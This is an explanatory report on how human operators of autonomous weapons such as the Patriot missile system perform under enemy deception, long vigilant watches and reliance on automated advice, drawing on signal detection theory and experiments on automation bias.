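# How human overseers of autonomous weapons perform under sustained deception and uncertainty

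## What does overseeing an autonomous weapon involve, and how can the overseer be misled?

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has switched it on. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists several that can do this under defined conditions: Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships at close range; Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system; Patriot, the US Army's surface-to-air missile system; and Harpy-class loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target.

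An autonomous weapon usually has a human operator, who approves its engagements, monitors them or can stop them. Military doctrine and the legal debate over autonomous weapons both rely on the operator to catch mistakes. But an enemy tries to cause mistakes, and any sign of one reaches the operator through the same screens as everything else. This report uses the Patriot missile system as an example throughout because US Army researchers have studied its crews for decades.

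### From detection to launch

During operations, only the control van of a Patriot battery is staffed. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes its crew of three. A tactical control officer, typically a lieutenant or warrant officer, makes the firing decisions. An assistant watches the same air picture, readies the launchers and presses the switch to fire. A communications operator handles reports and messages.

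The crew's work begins when the radar detects an object and the software starts following it as a "track". The software then classifies the track by how it looks and moves, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile, or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions. The next step is identification, which means working out whose it is. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment helps by sending the aircraft a radio query that friendly aircraft should answer with a coded reply. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken or wrongly set. So the crew also checks whether the aircraft is keeping to an agreed flight corridor, and asks higher headquarters what it knows.

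The crew then has to decide whether the rules allow it to fire. Graves and colleagues describe three weapon control statuses. Under "weapons free", a crew may fire at any air target that it has not positively identified as friendly. "Weapons tight" limits it to targets that meet the current criteria for a hostile, and "weapons hold" forbids firing except in self-defence or on a formal order. The operator then approves or vetoes the shot. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, notes in *Patriot Wars* that the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

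Crews engage ballistic and air-to-surface missiles on classification alone, without the identification step. This shortcut makes sense because no friendly ballistic missiles fly through the area, but an aircraft mislabeled as a missile loses the protection that IFF and flight corridors would have given it. Crews have little time to notice the mistake. Graves and colleagues put the whole flight of a medium-range ballistic missile at about seven minutes and that of a shorter-range one at about 160 seconds.

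Trained soldiers can draw different conclusions from the same radar data, even without time pressure. Graves and colleagues gave 20 soldiers from one air-defence brigade a desktop exercise built from still images of a radar display. In one problem, three unidentified aircraft gave no IFF reply while the battery was at weapons hold. The soldiers could choose more than one action. Eighteen asked battalion headquarters to verify the tracks, 18 chose to wait and watch, and one classified the aircraft as hostile. They disagreed more about what the aircraft were. Nine thought they were reconnaissance drones, eight thought they were attack drones sent against air defences, and nobody chose "impossible to determine". The exercise was small and had no running clock, so it provides little evidence about combat.

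### In the loop and on the loop

Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if the operator authorises it, so the operator is *in the loop*. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator halts it, so the operator is *on the loop*. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) applies the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation to air defence. The two modes correspond to adjacent levels on that scale. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6, it gives the operator a limited time to veto and then acts.

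Moving one step on the scale, from in the loop to on the loop, reverses the effect of the operator doing nothing. An operator in the loop who is distracted, confused or still thinking lets a real attacker through, while the same hesitation on the loop lets the weapon fire at whatever it has selected, including a friendly aircraft. Hawley adds that Patriot's automatic mode was close to all-or-none, with few points at which the crew could influence an engagement short of stopping it.

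Automation also changes the operator's work into what researchers call supervisory control, in which the machine runs the process from moment to moment while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in. *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) divides this task in air defence into five parts: knowing how mission, settings and crew roles fit together, setting the system up to match the mission, reading its data correctly, responding, and adapting when conditions change. It also reports how 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators ranked eight problems by how badly each could damage a mission. They ranked an incomplete understanding of how the system works first and identifying tracks from conflicting information sixth. These are opinions from a small group, and soldiers who worry less about conflicting information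 do not necessarily handle it better.

### Where false information comes from

Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes the interface as the operator's means of monitoring, deactivating or overriding a weapon, and for remote systems it is also the operator's only sensory contact with events. An operator in a control van, for example, cannot see an aircraft 60 kilometres away. If the data behind the display are false, they can mislead both the machine and its overseer.

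An enemy can mislead the overseer with decoys and false signals. Robitaille (2025), writing for Finabel, an organisation of European land-force commanders, describes an inflatable rocket launcher that carries heat sources and reproduces the radar and thermal signature of the real vehicle, and some target drones that can imitate the flight profile of an aircraft or cruise missile. Electronic systems such as the American NEMESIS are meant to saturate an enemy's sensors with false signals. An attacker can also spoof a position by transmitting false coordinates, so that a receiver places an aircraft, ship or drone where it is not. Firing at a decoy uses up one of the defender's missiles, and Robitaille notes that it can also reveal where the defender is.

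Equipment faults can make the display just as misleading even when no enemy is involved. A damaged receiver or bad data link can drop a real track, and interference between radars can create a track where there is no object.

Misclassification can occur even when the radar correctly measures a real object's speed and path, because the software may still attach the wrong label. Hawley calls Patriot's engagement logic "brittle", meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Graves and colleagues asked 26 Patriot specialists which events force a crew into a real decision, as opposed to a drill, and their answers included both system faults and misclassified tracks. One of Patriot's two friendly-fire shoot-downs in 2003 involved a system fault, a false missile track caused by radar interference. In the other, the system misclassified a British jet as an anti-radiation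 missile.

The operator often cannot tell these causes apart. For example, a track that appears at missile speed with no visible launch point could be an electronic decoy, interference, an aircraft with the wrong label, or a missile launched outside radar coverage. All of these look the same on the screen but require different responses. A fault requires repair or a second sensor, and a wrong label requires overriding that one track. If the cause is deception, the crew should also doubt the neighbouring tracks and consider what the enemy wants them to overlook. Identifying the cause may take longer than the crew has before a short-range missile hits.

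### Misleading and ambiguity-increasing deception

*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) distinguishes misleading deception, which makes the target confident of one false belief, from ambiguity-increasing deception, which adds conflicting or surplus signals so that the target cannot decide. Military writers still use this distinction.

Their example of the misleading kind is Germany's preparation for Barbarossa, the invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941. Germany could not hide the build-up on the border, so it made the build-up look like an exercise connected with invading Britain and played on Stalin's expectation that an ultimatum would come before any attack. The historian Barton Whaley, whom they quote, wrote that this left Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". Their example of the ambiguity-increasing kind is Plan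 Bodyguard, which supported the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies threatened invasions of Scandinavia, several parts of France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean. The Germans did not believe every threat, but there were enough threats to help keep troops in Norway and the Balkans when Germany needed them in France.

The two kinds of deception overlap. A plan to mislead often only confuses, because a prudent commander who half believes the false story still prepares for other possibilities. Daniel and colleagues were writing mainly about whole campaigns, though they thought most of their conclusions also held for battles. The point about hedging applies least well to weapon operators, because an operator with one track and two minutes to decide must either fire or not, while a commander can split an army between two coasts.

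War on the Rocks, a defence and strategy magazine, applies the same distinction to the electromagnetic spectrum, which modern forces use for most of their sensing. In air defence, dozens of decoys flying among real missiles would increase ambiguity, while an attacker flying in a friendly corridor at the agreed height would mislead the crew. A US Army manual excerpted by the Federation of American Scientists lists delay and paralysis among the effects of ambiguity. The effect of a crew's delay depends on whether the weapon needs its approval to fire. If it does (the crew is "in the loop"), an undecided crew holds fire, which helps an attacker. If the weapon fires unless the crew stops it (the crew is "on the loop"), indecision lets it shoot, which helps an enemy who wants the defender to waste missiles or hit its own side.

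### Signal detection theory

Both firing and holding fire can be wrong, so counting errors is not enough to describe how well someone oversees a weapon. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have applied to radar watch-keeping and many other tasks, separates two things that an error count mixes up: how well the observer can tell a threat from something harmless, and how much evidence the observer needs before saying "threat". *The Watching* (Gawron, 2019) outlines the theory. The observer faces either noise alone or a signal in noise, and each produces a range of evidence. The two ranges overlap, so the observer needs a cut-off above which to say "threat". Saying "threat" is a hit if the threat is real and a false alarm if it is not. Not saying it is a miss if the threat is real and a correct rejection if it is not.

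Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the observer separates real threats from everything else:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The response criterion, c, measures how much evidence the observer demands before saying "threat":

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the mean of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is about 1.64. A positive c means the observer is reluctant to say "threat", and a negative c means the observer is ready to say it. Observers can choose to change c, trading misses against false alarms, but to raise d′ they need better information or must make better use of what they have.

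Now take a system that follows 1,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile. It flags 95% of the hostile tracks and 5% of the harmless ones. On average:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 9.5 hits | 0.5 misses | 10 |
| Harmless | 49.5 false alarms | 940.5 correct rejections | 990 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Only 9.5 of the 59 alarms, about 16%, are real. Yet the system is very good by the usual standard, with a d′ of about 3.3 and a c of exactly 0. So few alarms are real because the base rate, the share of all tracks that are real threats, is low. If 500 of the thousand tracks were hostile, 95% of the same system's alarms would be real.

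Whether c = 0 is sensible depends on the stakes. Gawron gives the formula for the best cut-off, β, which is the ratio of likelihoods (threat to no threat) that an observer should demand before saying "threat":

β = [P(noise) ÷ P(signal)] × [value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm] ÷ [value of a hit + cost of a miss]

Here the first term is 990 ÷ 10, or 99. A c of 0 corresponds to a β of 1, so the system's setting is right only if the stakes on a hostile track are 99 times those on a harmless one. That may be fair if the hostile track is a missile with a nuclear warhead, but it is hard to defend if the hostile track is a small drone and the harmless one an airliner. With equal stakes, the best c rises to about 1.4, and the system would raise about seven alarms, six of them real, and miss four of the ten attackers.

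The theory's assumptions can fail on a battlefield. Gawron reports that the psychologist Donald Broadbent doubted that the two curves are normal and equally wide, that evidence falls along a single scale, and that observers are always rational. An enemy can also change the curves, because good decoys make harmless things look more like threats and disguise makes real threats look more harmless. If the enemy adds 100 decoys that the system flags as readily as real attackers, the alarms rise from 59 to 154 and about 6% of them are real, even though the software is no worse.

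### Measuring the overseer

The operator judges the alarms that the machine passes on. An operator who approved all 59 alarms would add nothing, while one who vetoed them all would be right 84% of the time but would stop no attacks. Overall accuracy is therefore close to useless as a measure of the operator's performance. Evaluators need four separate figures: wrongful engagements stopped, real threats missed, correct engagements wrongly vetoed, and time taken.

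An operator who vetoes 90% of the false alarms and mistakenly vetoes 10% of the true ones would prevent about 45 wrongful engagements, allow five, and lose one correct engagement in ten. The missed threats also include, on average, half a threat that the machine never flagged, which the operator could find only by searching the 941 tracks that raised no alarm. Time belongs with the other three measures because a correct veto has no effect after the missile has struck.

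All of these figures require someone to know what each track really was. In a laboratory, the experimenter knows because they created the tracks. In training, the right answer can be less clear. Graves and colleagues found that Patriot experts rarely agreed on every aspect of a scenario, so they scored soldiers by how close their answers were to a panel's consensus. Average scores fell from 76% in the basic module to between 42% and 53% in the three hardest, but these scores measure agreement with experts and only indirectly whether the soldiers were right. Combat records can lack examples of one kind of error. In 2017, Graves and colleagues could cite friendly aircraft that Patriot crews had shot down, but no recent US case in which a crew's decision had let a hostile weapon through. Researchers can use such a record to estimate how often operators wrongly fire, but it gives them almost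 no evidence of how often operators would wrongly hold fire.

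## How long can an operator stay alert for a rare threat?

Laboratory studies can show how often people miss threats, which combat records rarely do. In these studies, people watching a simple display begin to miss more threats within half an hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection the *vigilance decrement*. They have studied it since the 1940s but still disagree about its cause. Few of their experiments have used weapon operators.

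### The clock test

During the Second World War, British aircrew patrolled the Bay of Biscay for hours at a time, watching radar screens for blips that indicated German submarines. They missed more blips as a flight went on. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of the US National Research Council's book *Workload Transition*, notes that these observers had extensive training and an obvious reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

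Mackworth's 1948 clock test simulated a radar watch with a single hand that moved round a dial in regular steps. Over a two-hour session, observers had to report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. A telephone call in the middle of the watch improved accuracy, but urging observers to be especially attentive did not.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of vigilance research, reproduces results from three early laboratories that presented about 30 signals an hour. Observers caught roughly 67% to 85% of the signals at the start of the watch and 50% to 75% at the end. In many later experiments the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

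### Closer to a weapon operator's job

Gunn and colleagues (2005) had people watch for threat warnings during a simulated target-acquisition task with unmanned aircraft. Detection fell over the 32.4-minute task, although participants rated their workload as fairly low. In a follow-up, Parsons and colleagues (2007) let participants use a mouse to destroy each threat they detected, and the decline disappeared. Being able to act on a threat may keep people engaged. An operator supervising an automatic weapon in a quiet sector has little to do for most of the shift.

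Researchers at the University of Central Florida and the US Air Force Research Laboratory ran an experiment that more closely resembled the job of approving strikes. In it, 131 students each supervised four simulated unmanned aircraft for two hours. In the weapon-release task, software marked what it classified as enemy tanks in a still image and recommended whether to authorise a strike. The student had 20 seconds to confirm or reverse the recommendation. Friendly and enemy tanks differed only slightly, in dimensions and gun length. The software was right 86.7% of the time for about half the students and 60% of the time for the rest.

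With the less reliable software, accuracy held up fairly well for 45 minutes, fell through the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. At its lowest, it was far below the starting level (an effect size of about 2, where 0.8 counts as large). With the more reliable software, the largest drop was about half as big. Students also let more images time out after the first 45 minutes. On the weapon task, they agreed with the software's advice less often as the session went on, even when the advice was usually right.

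The late recovery probably came from motivation, since students could see their aircraft nearing the end of their routes. Crews who know when their shift ends still can't predict when an attack will come. The experiment is also a better test of sustained judgement than of watching for something rare, because students faced a strike decision about every two minutes.

Army drone operators can work eight-hour shifts. *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations* (Kelley, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) examined when performance starts to decline. The study tested 22 soldiers, not specifically drone operators, at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. Each sat in a drone simulator and watched a map of friendly and hostile symbols, pressing one key when a symbol changed and another when a threat appeared. They did this for two hours at 4 events a minute and for two hours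 at 19 events a minute, with a 15-minute break in between.

On the quiet watch, accuracy was about 92% in the first 15 minutes, 88% in the next 15 and roughly 80% for the remaining hour and a half. On the busy watch it averaged about 91%. This is only weak evidence that a busier task helps operators stay accurate. A statistical test of both watches together found no significant effect on accuracy, and when the researchers tested each watch separately, the decline on the quiet one only just reached the usual threshold for significance. Accuracy on the busy watch also fell when the soldiers came back for a second session, in which some of them tried possible remedies. Response times don't resolve the question, because Kelley and colleagues write that soldiers reacted faster on the busy watch but report averages that show the opposite (1.05 seconds on the quiet watch and 1.45 on the busy one).

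The study is still reasonable evidence that soldiers begin to perform worse within 15 to 30 minutes on a slow task. Even its quiet watch had an event every 15 seconds, which is probably busier than many real watches.

### What declines

An operator's detection rate can fall for at least three reasons: lower sensitivity (d′), a stricter response criterion (c), or lapses of attention, when for a few seconds nothing on the screen affects what the operator does.

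These causes affect a weapon crew differently. When d′ drops, the crew misses more attackers and fires on more friendly aircraft. With a stricter criterion, it misses more attackers but fires on fewer friendly aircraft. An operator on the loop, however, is often watching for the weapon's own rare mistakes, and one with a stricter criterion stops fewer wrongful engagements. During a lapse of attention, an operator can miss even an obvious threat.

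False alarms usually can't distinguish the first two causes, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate*. A loss of sensitivity raises false alarms and a stricter criterion lowers them, but people watching for rare signals make so few that the number has almost no room to fall. If it starts near zero, a stricter criterion looks just like lost sensitivity.

For example, suppose an observer has a d′ of 4 throughout a watch and sees 300 harmless events in each half-hour. The observer grows more cautious, so hits fall from 85% to 75% and the true false-alarm rate falls from about 0.15% to 0.04%. At those rates, observers would average about 0.5 false alarms in the first half-hour and 0.1 in the second, so most would make none in either. The formula for d′ does not work with a rate of zero, so researchers often count half a false alarm instead. The calculated d′ then drops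 from 3.97 to 3.61, although the observer can tell signals from noise just as well as before. A single stray key press in the first half-hour would have lowered that half-hour's figure to 3.75. Testing more observers does not fix this, because the error tends to run in the same direction for all of them.

Since researchers first applied signal detection theory to long watches, they have disagreed about whether observers become less sensitive to signals or more cautious about reporting them. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that observers become more cautious, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity, measured as d′, falls. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues covered 138 experimental conditions and found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority. Thomson and colleagues replied in 2016 that scarce false alarms could have produced many such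 results. They had people watch a stream of words for four-legged animals and added other creatures as lures, which drew out more false alarms. When they compared responses to targets and lures alone, people had become more cautious but no less sensitive. Klein and Feltmate accept that measured losses can be artefacts of scarce false alarms, but think this doesn't justify ruling out real losses in every situation.

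Researchers can distinguish a "no" from a failure to answer by requiring a response to every event. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, had people judge each image in a continuous stream as short or long, with one in ten long. Hits and false alarms both declined over time. The criterion rose, with no detectable change in d′. People also failed to answer more often as time went on, but this did not cause the criterion shift. However, the task gave people something to do every two seconds, which a real watch does not.

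Another way is to include lapses in the mathematics. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, asked people recruited online to imagine that they were guarding a computer network. Every 1.5 seconds for 12 minutes, four three-digit readings appeared. Readings from normal activity averaged 490 and readings from malicious activity averaged 510, with a wide overlap, and one set in five was malicious. The researchers modelled the chance that a person would report an attack as:

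P(yes) = (1 − φ) × Φ((R − κ) ÷ τ) + φ × π

R is the average of the four readings, κ is the person's cut-off, and τ is the random error in their estimate of the average. Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. φ is the lapse rate, the share of trials on which the person is not paying attention, and π is the chance that they guess "yes" on those trials.

Among the 180 people analysed, the lapse rate rose from about 5% in the first four minutes to 7% in the last four, and the chance of guessing "yes" during a lapse fell from 0.70 to 0.56. The cut-off did not change. Random error fell from 8.7 to 8.0, so people became slightly better at the task when they were paying attention. These changes partly cancelled out, and the hit rate changed by only about one percentage point. Lapses matter more when a threat is easy to see, and the chance of missing an unmistakable attack,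 calculated from these averages, doubles from about 1.5% to 3.1%.

The steady cut-off is unusual. Gyles and colleagues suggest it held because their instructions gave people a number, 500, that separated most normal readings from most malicious ones, so nobody had to learn a threshold or remember a vague impression. An operator's cut-off may also drift less with an explicit limit for speed or altitude than when the operator must judge whether a track "looks hostile".

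These studies best support the explanation that observers miss more signals over time because they grow more reluctant to report them, with lapses of attention adding to the misses. A real loss of sensitivity is most plausible when events come quickly and the observer must compare each one with a remembered standard.

In 1978 the psychologist Angus Craig proposed that observers grow reluctant to report signals because they begin a session expecting more than they will get, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. His analysis of 30 published studies fitted this explanation well. A crew that trains on exercises full of attacks and then deploys to a quiet sector may go through the same adjustment. If so, an enemy could make the crew more reluctant to report threats by staying quiet for weeks.

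### Quiet watches and busy ones

Craig's account explains a shift in criterion but not why attention lapses or sensitivity falls. The most influential explanation for both is that sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource. Grier (2003) defended this view against the idea that monotony makes people mindless, pointing out that people find vigilance tasks demanding and stressful. If the resource runs down with use, performance should fall faster on a busy watch than on a quiet one, and fastest when threats are also hard to tell from harmless objects.

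Theories of underload predict nearly the reverse. An operator with too little to do disengages and starts thinking about other things, so performance should drop early in a quiet watch, while steady work should keep the operator on task. A related theory, resource control, holds that mental capacity stays the same but more of it gradually goes to thoughts unrelated to the task. On this view, a good enough reason to concentrate should restore performance.

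Laboratory work on event rates supports depletion, since detection generally falls more steeply when harmless events come faster. *Neuroergonomics*, a review of brain measurement at work, also reports that blood flow in the brain slows as detection falls, but only when people do the task, not when they merely look at the display. This is consistent with depletion but does not prove it, because blood flow might also slow when people put in less effort.

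The drone simulation results are harder to explain with a simple version of depletion. The Central Florida students rated their workload at only about 36 out of 100, yet their performance still declined. Their sense of engagement dropped sharply over the two hours, as underload theories predict. Their performance then recovered in the last 15 minutes without a rest, which is odd if their mental resources had run out. The researchers suggest that the work drained the students slowly and that a final burst of effort made up for it. If extra effort can hide depletion in this way, the theory becomes difficult to refute.

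Several of these processes probably operate together. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, participants spent about 12 minutes tracking a target in a driving task while responding to some signals and ignoring others. The results supported both the overload and underload explanations, as well as the idea that people shift their attention when something else seems more worth doing. Klein and Feltmate likewise expect no single explanation to cover every case.

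In air defence, a single shift can bring hours of inactivity and then a raid. Kelley and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that under-occupied operators are most prone to error when demands suddenly increase. Average performance over a steady two-hour session is a poor guide to how operators handle that sudden increase.

### From students to crews

Real threats are much rarer than laboratory signals, which probably makes operators worse at detecting them on real watches. Signals made up 20% of events in Gyles and colleagues' experiment and 10% in Skinner and colleagues'. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes military operators who search sonar images of the sea floor and may go through an entire dataset without finding a threat. Detection gets less accurate as signals become rarer. Gyles and colleagues cite an experiment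 by Claypoole and colleagues (2019) in which signals made up 2% of events or less, and the hit rate fell by about 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six. That task also differed from Gyles and colleagues' in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole difference between the two results.

More complex displays have given mixed results. In experiments by Jack Adams and his colleagues in the 1960s, people watched 6 to 36 sources at once, sometimes for several hours, with little or no decline in performance, but they missed many signals throughout. Harry Jerison, by contrast, found that performance on three displays began to drop from the first signals. In a study for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, 52 people monitored a simulated air-traffic radar for two hours, with 16 aircraft and 10 signals every half-hour. They took longer to detect signals as the session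 went on. Assessments of a weapon crew should therefore measure how many threats it misses overall as well as how much its performance declines, because a crew that misses a third of threats all day shows no decline.

Training sometimes prevents detection from declining over time. Fisk and Schneider (1981) gave people several hundred practice trials, until detection became fast and almost effortless, and their performance then did not decline. But this kind of practice suits signals that always look the same, and an enemy who uses disguise has good reason to vary it. Training also did not prevent a decline among Mackworth's radar observers over the Bay of Biscay.

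Some features of military work should make crews do better than students. The stakes are real, and people in monitoring jobs often get breaks from the screen that laboratory subjects do not. Crews also work together, and in a Patriot van two people watch the same air picture. If each missed 20% of threats independently, both would miss only 4%. But they share a display and the same dull hours, so their misses will often coincide, and the true figure is probably between 4% and 20%.

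The largest gap in the research is the lack of long studies. The drone studies that Kelley and colleagues reviewed lasted from 12 minutes to four hours, which is half a shift at most, and sleep loss can make alertness decline faster. It would be hard to fill this gap from operational records, because estimating a miss rate of 20% to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 real threats, and a unit that meets one a month would need five years to see that many.

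## When do operators accept a machine's wrong judgement?

Observers in most vigilance experiments search for threats unaided, but the operator of an autonomous weapon usually works with software that has already searched, and must decide how far to trust the results. *Automation complacency* means checking a machine less because one assumes it is working. *Automation bias* means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing what it fails to flag, despite other evidence. Operators can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice.

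### How checking stops

Complacency often begins as a sensible use of time. In a Patriot van, the assistant who watches the air picture also readies the launchers, and checking the software's labels takes time away from that work. If the software has labelled every track correctly all morning, the assistant may start to check less without ever deciding to trust it. Someone who rarely looks at the data behind a label can miss even an obvious error.

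Automation bias can affect an operator who is looking straight at the track. To identify an aircraft unaided, an operator has to compare its speed, height, route and IFF replies, and perhaps call headquarters. A "hostile" label gives the operator an answer without that work. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka called this a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing". The operator treats the machine's answer as a rule of thumb, and stops looking for evidence or gives too little weight to evidence that conflicts with it.

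Experience does not remove automation bias, and the design of the display can make it worse. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and concludes that interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained pilots.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two kinds of error that occur when operators accept a machine's wrong judgement. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as when software misses an incoming missile and the crew does not look for it. In an error of commission, the operator acts on wrong advice, as when someone approves a shot at an airliner that the software has labelled hostile.

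These categories fit an operator in the loop better than one on the loop, who accepts a wrong target by doing nothing. The weapons-related experiments in this section all asked people to make an active choice, so their results apply more to operators in the loop.

### Why steady reliability makes failures harder to catch

The first experimental evidence of complacency came from a flight simulation on a personal computer, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people performed a manual tracking task and managed fuel over four 30-minute sessions while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions it missed. The share that the routine caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for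 others.

After about 20 minutes of monitoring automation alongside two other tasks, people caught substantially fewer of its failures if its reliability stayed constant than if it kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. So the failures were visible, and people missed them because the other two tasks had drawn their attention away.

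Molloy and Parasuraman followed this up in 1996 with automation that failed only once in a session, which is closer to what a crew faces when its software rarely makes a serious mistake. People were more likely to miss the failure if they had other tasks to run or if it came late in the session.

The 1993 experiment is better evidence about steady reliability than about high reliability, because the people whose automation performed steadily included some whose automation was always poor. In a 2016 review quoted by Kahn and colleagues, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera report that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

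One likely reason is that checking a reliable machine rarely turns up an error. Suppose each track takes 30 seconds to check. If the software mislabels one track in ten, an operator finds an error for every five minutes of checking, on average. If it mislabels one in a thousand, finding an error takes more than eight hours of checking, and in that time the operator sees nothing to remind them what an error looks like. Automation that gets visibly worse from time to time does remind them, which may be why the people in the 1993 experiment whose automation changed in reliability kept checking.

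Better software can reduce the total number of mistakes even if its operator becomes less watchful. In an invented example, one program mislabels 10% of tracks and its operator catches 80% of the errors, so 2% of tracks stay wrong. A better program mislabels only 1%, and its operator, who has largely stopped checking, catches 30% of the errors, so 0.7% of tracks stay wrong. But if an enemy finds a way to make either program mislabel ten tracks in a raid, the first operator would miss two of the errors and the second would miss seven. A good average record is therefore weak evidence that the operator will catch errors that an enemy causes.

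Operators who divide their attention sensibly among several tasks will still miss some failures, so a missed failure does not by itself prove complacency. To show complacency, a researcher would need to compare how often the operator looked at the relevant data with how often they should have looked.

### When following the machine is reasonable

Similarly, accepting wrong advice is not always a mistake in reasoning. Suppose an operator must call a track friendly or hostile and is right with probability p, while the machine is right with probability q. If their errors are independent, then when the two disagree:

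P(machine is right) = q(1 − p) ÷ [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

The result is above one half whenever q is greater than p. An operator who is right 80% of the time should normally defer to a machine that is right 95% of the time, because the machine will be right in about 83% of their disagreements. The operator will then accept the machine's wrong judgement in the other 17%. Avoiding those errors requires further evidence about the particular track, not just knowledge of average accuracy.

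The formula also separates two reasons an operator might accept bad advice. The operator may overestimate q, perhaps because nobody has explained where the software fails, or may know q well enough but ignore evidence that this particular answer is wrong. Experiments on weapons tasks have mostly tested people who had no way of knowing q.

### Tomahawk retargeting

The US Navy developed the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that commanders can redirect in flight, and expected to launch up to 128 missiles in one strike. Someone would have to decide quickly which missile to send to a newly discovered target. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether a computer should recommend the missile.

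Sixty-four students from a systems engineering class at the University of Virginia trained for about an hour and a half and then made two decisions on paper. For each, they heard a briefing, saw a projected map and circled a missile on a printed table of missiles and targets. For one decision, the table included shaded circles ranking three candidate missiles. For half the students, the top-ranked missile was the wrong choice, because they had intelligence the ranking algorithm could not take into account.

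Students decided much faster with the rankings (partial η² = 0.37, where 0.14 usually counts as a large effect). They took about as long when the rankings were wrong as when they were right, which may mean few of them stopped to resolve the conflict. More students chose the wrong missile when the rankings were wrong (p = 0.024).

That p-value should be treated with some caution. Cummings and Guerlain used a McNemar test, which compares two answers from the same person, but each student appears to have seen either correct rankings or incorrect ones, not both. Each student also made only one decision with the rankings, so the result for incorrect rankings comes from about 32 answers. Still, the students had the information they needed to reject those rankings, which makes this a more direct test of automation bias than most.

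Experienced people can also accept a machine's wrong judgement. Cummings and Guerlain cite a 2001 experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice building up in flight. Compared with pilots who had no computer advice, those with accurate advice did better and those with wrong advice did worse. Cummings and Guerlain left the recommendations out of their next prototype, which would list the missiles able to reach a target and let the controller choose.

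### Random advice about whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 558 people in two experiments presented as drone warfare. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible then agreed or disagreed at random, though participants did not know its responses were random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

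| | Laboratory experiment (135 people) | Online experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

In the online experiment, people who heard the robot disagree with them made final judgements that were right less than half the time. Random advice can have this effect because people's initial judgements were right 65% of the time, so a robot that contradicted them was wrong about 65% of the time.

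People deferred to the robot mostly when they were unsure. In the laboratory experiment, initial confidence averaged 49 out of 100 among those who changed their answer and 66 among those who kept it. Online participants rated the robot as more capable at the task than themselves (3.8 versus 2.9 out of 5), so changing their answers was consistent with that belief.

The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than the same robot on a screen. Online, people changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1% with a plain machine that showed its answers in a text box. Text on an air-defence display might therefore have nearly as much influence as a humanlike assistant.

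Participants were also less willing to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, so in this experiment wrong advice prevented shots more easily than it caused them. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation.

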